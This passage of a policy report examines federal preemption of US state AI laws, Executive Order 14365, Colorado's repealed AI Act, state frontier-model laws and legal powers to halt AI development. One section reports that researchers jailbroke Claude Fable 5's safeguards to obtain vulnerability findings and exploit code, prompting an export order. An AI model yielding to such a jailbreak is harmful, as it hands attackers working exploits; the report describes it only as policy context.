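CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, cites about 1,200 "proposals and laws". Including proposals makes the burden sound larger than it is, because nobody has to comply with them. Trahan's office names only three state laws as targets of section 9.

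Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a more concrete example at a debate on 1 December 2026. He complained that online safety laws may require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real conflict, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because its savings clauses leave age verification to the states. Schruers also worries about small businesses, but they have little to fear from laws for companies that train above 10^26 operations.

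Industry has a better argument about frontier models themselves. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the others, whose voters have no say in its law. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, adds that a patchwork of fifty laws could put the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

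The states mainly argue that Congress has not done the job. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, says states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objects to freezing state laws even briefly, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. He also writes that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws.

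Public opinion favours more AI regulation, though not necessarily by states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The two sides are closer on frontier AI than on other subjects. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. His own bill went further, presumably because no federal law existed. States would lose little by giving up authority over catastrophic risks if Congress passed strong rules and a later administration enforced them. Otherwise, a federal ceiling on state rules would stop states from stepping in again.

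### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Sixteen days later, Trahan released the version of the bill that sets a floor. She had accepted a ceiling in July, when the bill needed Republican leaders to bring it to a vote, but she will be in the majority from January.

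Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats can pass a floor in the House without Republican votes, but they are four votes short of the sixty that most bills need in the Senate. Trump could also veto it, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He wants a light national standard, so he is unlikely to favor a bill that protects stricter state laws. A bill with a ceiling would now have trouble in the House. The elections have therefore made a federal override of state laws less likely, but they have probably not made a strong federal law much more likely.

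The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, so more states may adopt AI laws while Congress argues. Incoming committee leaders in Congress are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own powers.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. By early December, the House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. At the December debate, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either. Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate in November and plans to reintroduce his bill there in the coming session.

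## Executive action against state AI laws, and the states' response

On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal law that overrides their AI rules. By late November 2026 the order had not led to any court ruling against a state AI law. Colorado had nonetheless repealed the law that Trump singled out, while New York, Illinois and Connecticut had adopted new ones.

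### What the order requires

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the order as protecting companies from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". In the text published by the Federal Register (2025), Trump calls on Congress to set a national standard and wants agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until it does. He does not declare any state law void.

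The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs", and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure clause matters more for frontier AI, because state frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information.

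States on the list would lose some of their broadband money. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, and about $21 billion remained after states had planned their networks. States had hoped to spend much of this on "non-deployment" uses, anything other than building networks. The order makes listed states ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep a grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

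The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.

| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January, merged into a new body in October |
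| Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in June |
| Broadband conditions | 11 March 2026 | States still waiting for full guidance on 30 September |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final by 29 November |
| FCC proceeding on a reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due in June, since there was no list |
| Proposal to Congress for a national law | No date | Published on 20 March |

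### The missing list and the broadband money

In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, noted that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department's delay mattered most, because the broadband penalty and the FCC's proceeding both depended on the department's list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributes the delays partly to the difficulty of inventing policies that would survive in court.

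The list would not have cancelled any law. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a guide from the law firm Baker Botts, explains that a state law stays enforceable until the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction, which could take months or years. The firm told companies to keep complying in the meantime.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance a few days before the March deadline. It wanted more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money, but Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that nobody knew how his department would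 apply the AI condition. In September, NTIA directed some of the $21 billion to a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses still without service, and said it would not issue more guidance on other uses right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

The threat was awkward for the administration's own party. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy joined four colleagues in urging the department to release the guidance. The condition is also legally doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress may attach clear conditions to grants if they relate to the purpose of the money. But an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own conditions, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD. That is probably why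 the order requires the broadband notice to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the networks the programme pays for.

The uncertainty could have deterred states more than a published list would have, since every state with an AI law had reason to fear losing its share. But Connecticut and Illinois went ahead anyway.

In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the Justice Department's task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force that also coordinates prosecutions of fraudsters, criminal organisations and foreign states that misuse AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the new body took over the old one's open matters and staff, so it can still sue states. Its other work may now take up some of the same lawyers' time.

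### Whether the executive can displace state law

The Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the regulations that statutes authorise take priority over state law. An executive order that rests on none of these does not. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) raised this objection within days of the signing, writing that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

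The government can answer that the order claims no such power. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and the task force must convince a judge that a state law is invalid for some other reason. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created the group, repeats the order's three grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The federal government has often sued states on grounds like these. Butler's objection therefore rules out Trump abolishing state laws himself, but not the lawsuits.

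The lawsuits also face problems. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states, but the California and New York frontier laws apply to local and outside developers alike. The federal government would instead have to argue that one state is regulating AI for the whole country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

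The claim that federal regulations override state law is even harder to make for frontier safety, because there are almost no federal regulations on the subject for a state law to conflict with. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made them permanent.

### The FTC's proposal

The FTC tried to find the missing conflict in a much older statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that applies this ban to AI. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning. Consumers generally expect accurate answers from AI, so a company that deliberately steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect may be deceiving them,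 even if it does so to obey a state law. The state law would then require something that federal law forbids. In its announcement the FTC (2026) called state laws of this kind "impliedly preempted" wherever they clash with federal regulation. (Preemption is implied when Congress has not written it into a statute but a court finds that the two laws cannot work together.)

EPIC replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (EPIC (2026)). The second claim is a little too broad, because the Supreme Court held in *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982) that an agency's regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. But the FTC proposed guidance, which does not have the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's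 claim, made in the introduction to a rule, that its approval of drug labels overrode state law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, also objected that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate. It warned that officials could use such a vague standard to informally pressure developers. Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work.

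The disclaimers that EFF criticises in the proposal also make it harder for the commission to persuade a court that state and federal law conflict. If a company can avoid deceiving customers by telling them that it adjusted a model to comply with state law, it can obey both laws.

Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on the state frontier laws, because a developer can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing its model's outputs. It could matter for a stricter law, such as one that required models to withhold accurate instructions for making a pathogen. But the FTC would still have to argue that consumers reasonably expect to get those instructions.

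### Colorado's AI Act, from signature to repeal

Colorado's AI law is the only state law that Trump's order specifically criticises. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. The businesses also had to manage the risks, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when they were using one and let them appeal against a bad result.

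Like the EU's high-risk rules, the act regulated AI by its use and had no training-compute threshold, so it would have done little to support a halt even if it had survived. Its fate is the clearest example so far of federal pressure on a state AI law.

Polis had reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in their 2025 session. In a special session that August, they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

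In his order, Trump claimed that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that the state was violating its freedom of speech by making it change what its models produce. The Justice Department joined the case later that month, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unequal results while exempting discrimination intended to increase diversity.

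No court ruled on these arguments. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which Broadband Breakfast describes as based on notice. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in a decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly impact assessments. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law takes effect in January 2027, and the 2024 act never applied to anyone.

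Colorado's retreat began before the suits, though they probably affected its timing and result. Legislators had postponed the act before Trump signed his order, and a working group convened by Polis proposed a replacement in March, before xAI sued. Local businesses had lobbied against the act from the beginning. With the act due to take effect in ten weeks, the suits raised the prospect of a long and expensive defence of a law that the governor doubted. A defeat could also have set a precedent against other states. By rewriting the act, Colorado avoided that risk, and xAI and the federal government got much of what they wanted without having to win in court.

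The FTC's July proposal targeted a Colorado act that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) reports that some observers had expected the commission to drop the idea after the repeal. The commission may have wanted to discourage other states from copying the act.

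A state that passed a halt would face the same kind of pressure. More than two years passed between the signing of Colorado's law and its final start date, and opponents used the time to lobby, sue and negotiate. A long preparation period would give opponents of a halt a similar opportunity, and they could point to larger losses than Colorado businesses faced.

### Stopping a bill with a letter

The White House has also tried to stop state bills from passing. On 12 February 2026, its office for relations with the states wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate about HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. The office was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died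 in the Senate.

A letter has no legal force, and no court can review it. It can persuade legislators who belong to the president's party and need his goodwill, and it is easier to use than a lawsuit. Axios reported in April that White House officials were calling legislators in several Republican states about bills they disliked. The method has limits even in Republican states. In June, Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5% of the vote, against a sitting senator.

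### Four state laws for frontier developers

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, before the order and a year after he vetoed the stronger SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The larger developers must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. These summaries are the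 most useful part of the law for a halt because they give officials some information about models that a company has not released.

New York's RAISE Act was considerably stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, and the legislature enacted them in March 2026. The amended law drops the prohibition and closely follows California's. From January 2027, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

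Hochul presented the changes as a way to give two large states a common standard. A common standard makes a federal override harder to justify, since companies cannot complain much about two similar laws. But the changes also removed the provision in New York's law that was closest to what a halt would need. Even the original version relied on each developer to judge its own model before release, and officials could only have gone to court afterwards.

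Illinois's SB 315, adopted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent auditor check every year, starting in 2028, whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Illinois is the first state to require such audits. They address a weakness in the California law, under which a company mostly reports on itself, but an auditor who finds a violation can't stop a model.

Connecticut's SB 5 deals mainly with subjects other than frontier AI, such as chatbots and automated hiring. Its rules for frontier developers chiefly protect employees who report serious safety risks. On 7 May 2026, a week before Colorado's repeal, the trade group CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast.

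None of the four laws lets a state official stop a training run or keep a model off the market because it is dangerous. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for a repeated one. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents has complied, no matter how capable its next model is. State attorneys general might persuade a court to block a harmful product under general consumer protection law, but they would need evidence of harm in their own state, and such a case probably could not stop a training run in another state.

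The laws passed partly because they don't include a power to order a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and both took part in the Illinois negotiations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can set a national standard before Congress does. Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers the subject at The Capitol Forum, expects a federal law on the same model to meet less resistance from the industry. The companies would be unlikely to cooperate in the same way on a law that included a power to order a halt.

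The order's clause on forced disclosure could still lead to a challenge to these laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and similar content. A developer or the Justice Department could argue that a published account of catastrophic risk is also forced speech on a disputed subject. California could answer that it requires facts about a company's own safety practices, and courts have long let states require factual disclosures from businesses. Confidential incident reports should be easier to defend than published frameworks because they require little public speech. A ruling against SB 53 would also threaten the other laws that rely on published frameworks.

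### What state officials want from Washington

In late September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to pass federal AI rules without overriding state ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked for mandatory safety tests, public findings from incident reports, and international coordination to manage the pace of AI and prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence". The call for international coordination goes further than any law their states have enacted.

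The National Governors Association took a more cautious position on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks, while states regulate how people use AI in areas they already oversee. Under that division, a halt would be a federal responsibility. The governors would lose little power to stop a model, since none of their states' AI laws provides it, but they could lose the safety frameworks and incident reports if Congress did not replace them.

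## Stopping a model under general export law: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, while Congress and the states argued over new AI laws, the Commerce Department used a general export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. According to National Law Review, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

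### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, refused most cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

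Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He describes the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic says it saw only a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws.

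Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

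Lutnick justified the order by warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter. He did not explain what had created the risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. It objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

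Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence with its order, so outsiders could not check its claims.

The order also came during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials may have been sincerely worried about Fable 5, but a power they can use against one company without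 publishing reasons also makes it easy to punish that company.

### How the government lifted the order

The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when a second letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

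In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic in the 30 June letter: to deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised more, including early government access to models that advance capabilities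 relevant to national security.

These terms gave the government influence over future releases that the June executive order on voluntary testing had not given it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials resort to blunt tools because the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems such a process finds.

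### How an export-licensing letter works

Lawyers call Lutnick's order an "is informed" letter. Export regulations prohibit companies from knowingly supporting certain uses, such as weapons programmes or work by the military intelligence services of particular countries, even with products that normally need no licence. They also allow BIS to inform one company that a specific export carries an unacceptable risk of such a use. Once the company has the letter, it needs a licence for that export. It can apply through an online portal but cannot lawfully export until BIS approves.

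BIS can do this without a new statute because Congress gave the executive branch the underlying power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act also exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking steps, so BIS does not have to seek public comments. Nor does it have to publish or publicly justify the letter, which is a private notice to one company. The public could read this one because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

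BIS had used the method before. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI. But Nvidia was shipping a physical product abroad, whereas most of Anthropic's customers never receive the model and only send it questions over the internet.

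Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the rule on military intelligence, which names particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The second was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

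Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the use of that section. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the military intelligence rule, which has its own procedure for letters from BIS. If the members read the section on emerging technologies correctly, his answer is harder to accept for that section.

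### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legality depends mainly on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and access to it.

Weights are the easiest to control, because a company that sends them abroad or gives them to a foreign employee hands over the technology itself. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A control on weights would not affect ordinary customers, though, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

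A model's answers might also qualify as technology, which export rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a controlled hacking tool could therefore be covered. But this would justify blocking only those particular answers. To block the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

Lutnick's letter went further and treated any access by a foreigner as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the law considerably. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and a customer who types a question sees neither. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of software as outside export controls.

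The government could answer that access to a model gradually reveals the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program from its machine-readable version, which is also possible but laborious. The comparison helps Anthropic because BIS does not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export, but it helps less if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering.

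Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, although it had said publicly that the order fell short of a fair legal process.

### What the order left untouched

The order cut off access to a finished model. It did not stop Anthropic from training another, and Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep working on Fable 5. Running at a third of its rated speed, the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could have completed about half of a training run of 10^26 operations in those 18 days.

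Even as a ban on access, the order stopped use worldwide partly by accident, because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners and so shut the models down for both. With time to prepare, a developer could check its customers' nationality, keep selling to Americans and still comply with the same order.

Export law can affect training by restricting who works on it. Foreign researchers who handle weights receive the technology directly, so BIS has a much stronger case for requiring a licence for them than for customers. Frontier companies depend heavily on foreign staff, and losing them could badly slow a training run. But a company could continue training with citizens and permanent residents, and Rozenshtein points out that a licence requirement might exclude the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

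BIS can also stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence, and it defines support very broadly. A developer training a general-purpose model for the American market would rarely know of any connection to such work. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* warned that the reasoning behind the Fable order could support licensing across the industry. Those licences would govern foreign access, and a developer that trained in the United States, employed no foreigners on the project and kept the model in-house would export nothing.

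### The Defense Production Act

Unlike export law, the Defense Production Act applies to what companies do inside the United States. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting rules on the act's information-gathering section, but Title I contains stronger powers. Under Title I, the president can require companies to put defence orders first and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence.

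*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that did not meet them to give other work priority over developing dangerous models. The second kind of order could in principle fill a data centre with other work and leave no capacity for training.

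The survey calls such a use "unprecedentedly aggressive". No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, not to restrict production. A developer would argue that a law meant to increase supply cannot be used to prevent it, and would cite *West Virginia v. EPA* on the need for clear permission from Congress.

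The government would have a better argument if it redirected the chips than if it ordered companies to leave them idle. An order giving hospitals or cyberdefence first claim on computing power is recognisably an allocation, unlike an order to leave it unused. The redirection would still be vulnerable if officials had plainly chosen those uses as a pretext for stopping training.

The penalties are also weak. A company that disobeys a Title I order faces the same $10,000 fine as one that withholds information, so the government would need a court injunction to make a rich developer comply. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a halt lasting decades would need many renewals.

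### Emergency powers after *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

IEEPA covers services, so in that respect it fits AI better than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the Act, and an AI model's answers may qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

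In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the Act in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. It lets a president "regulate" importation, and the Court held six to three that this does not include the power to tax imports. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices in the majority added that Congress must speak clearly to give a president a power of such economic importance. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

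The ruling did not take away a president's power to stop an American developer from selling access to foreigners, because a halt is a prohibition, not a tax, and the Act expressly allows prohibitions. A president could also try to ban imports of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. That would keep hardware from new clusters but would not stop the chips already running in American data centres.

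The ruling matters more for purely domestic training. A president would have to argue that an American company training a model on its own chips was taking part in a foreign transaction. He might point to foreign investors or foreign-made hardware, but that argument would extend the Act to much of the US economy. After *Learning Resources*, at least six justices seem likely to resist reading such a broad power into general wording. The emergency would also have to come largely from abroad. Theft of a model by foreign hackers would meet that test more easily than the risk of an American model escaping its developer's control.

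### Lesser powers

*Existing Authorities* also examines laws that could reach some developers or some models. The table gives the three that come closest to stopping one.

| Power | How officials could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require contractors to have frontier models reviewed before release, or to follow set practices in training | A developer can give up its government contracts |
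| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue a developer for unfair or deceptive practices; past settlements have made companies delete models built on illegally collected data | Works case by case, and courts would have to accept unsafe development as harm to consumers |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centres in an emergency, if courts treat them as devices that emit radio waves | No president has used it, and it covers only devices that could serve as navigation aids |

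### Could the government already order a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, claims in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require companies to slow frontier development today "with essentially no further preparation". Its simplest option is a temporary pause, under which companies would have to stop training and use all their computing power to serve customers. Outside auditors with deep access to the companies would check compliance, with help from protected whistleblowers.

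Under a milder option, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Another would let them use AI for their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group's case is mainly practical. An auditor can check how a data centre divides its work more easily than whether a model is safe. A pause on these terms would also be easier to accept than switching off the chips, because developers could keep earning money. The group admits that companies could get around part of the pause, for example by stockpiling training data.

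Its legal case is much thinner. It mentions the Defense Production Act only in passing, and concedes that some proposals, including an agency able to compel audits, may need Congress. *Existing Authorities* asks whether existing law could support a full system for licensing chips, training and release, and its short answer is "no". The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so a president cannot rely on an emergency alone.

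These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a full licensing system is a much larger undertaking than a short pause at a few companies. A president could draft a Title I order that gave other work priority over training, and companies might obey it for a while. Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours, but it lost only two products for less than three weeks and kept its other models and training runs. A company facing an open-ended ban on training would have far more reason to sue, and a judge could suspend the order within weeks. The government could probably start a slowdown under existing law but could not count on sustaining it.

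Companies sometimes comply without any order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, because the White House asked it to. Fable 5 was still offline at the time, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

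Companies would find it harder to grant a request to stop training, since each would fear that its rivals would carry on, and an agreement among them might break antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way around the antitrust problem. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements for the national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The government could use it to approve a joint pause, but could not force any company to join.

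## Which rules lasted, and why

By December 2026, governments had undone five of the measures described so far, and three still applied. Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, but political scientists have studied the survival of ordinary laws for decades, and their findings explain some of these outcomes.

### Eight measures compared

In the table, the count starts on the day a government issued the measure or, for the AI Act, the day it entered into force. It ends on the day the measure lost its force or its start date. For the three measures that still apply, it runs to 1 December 2026.

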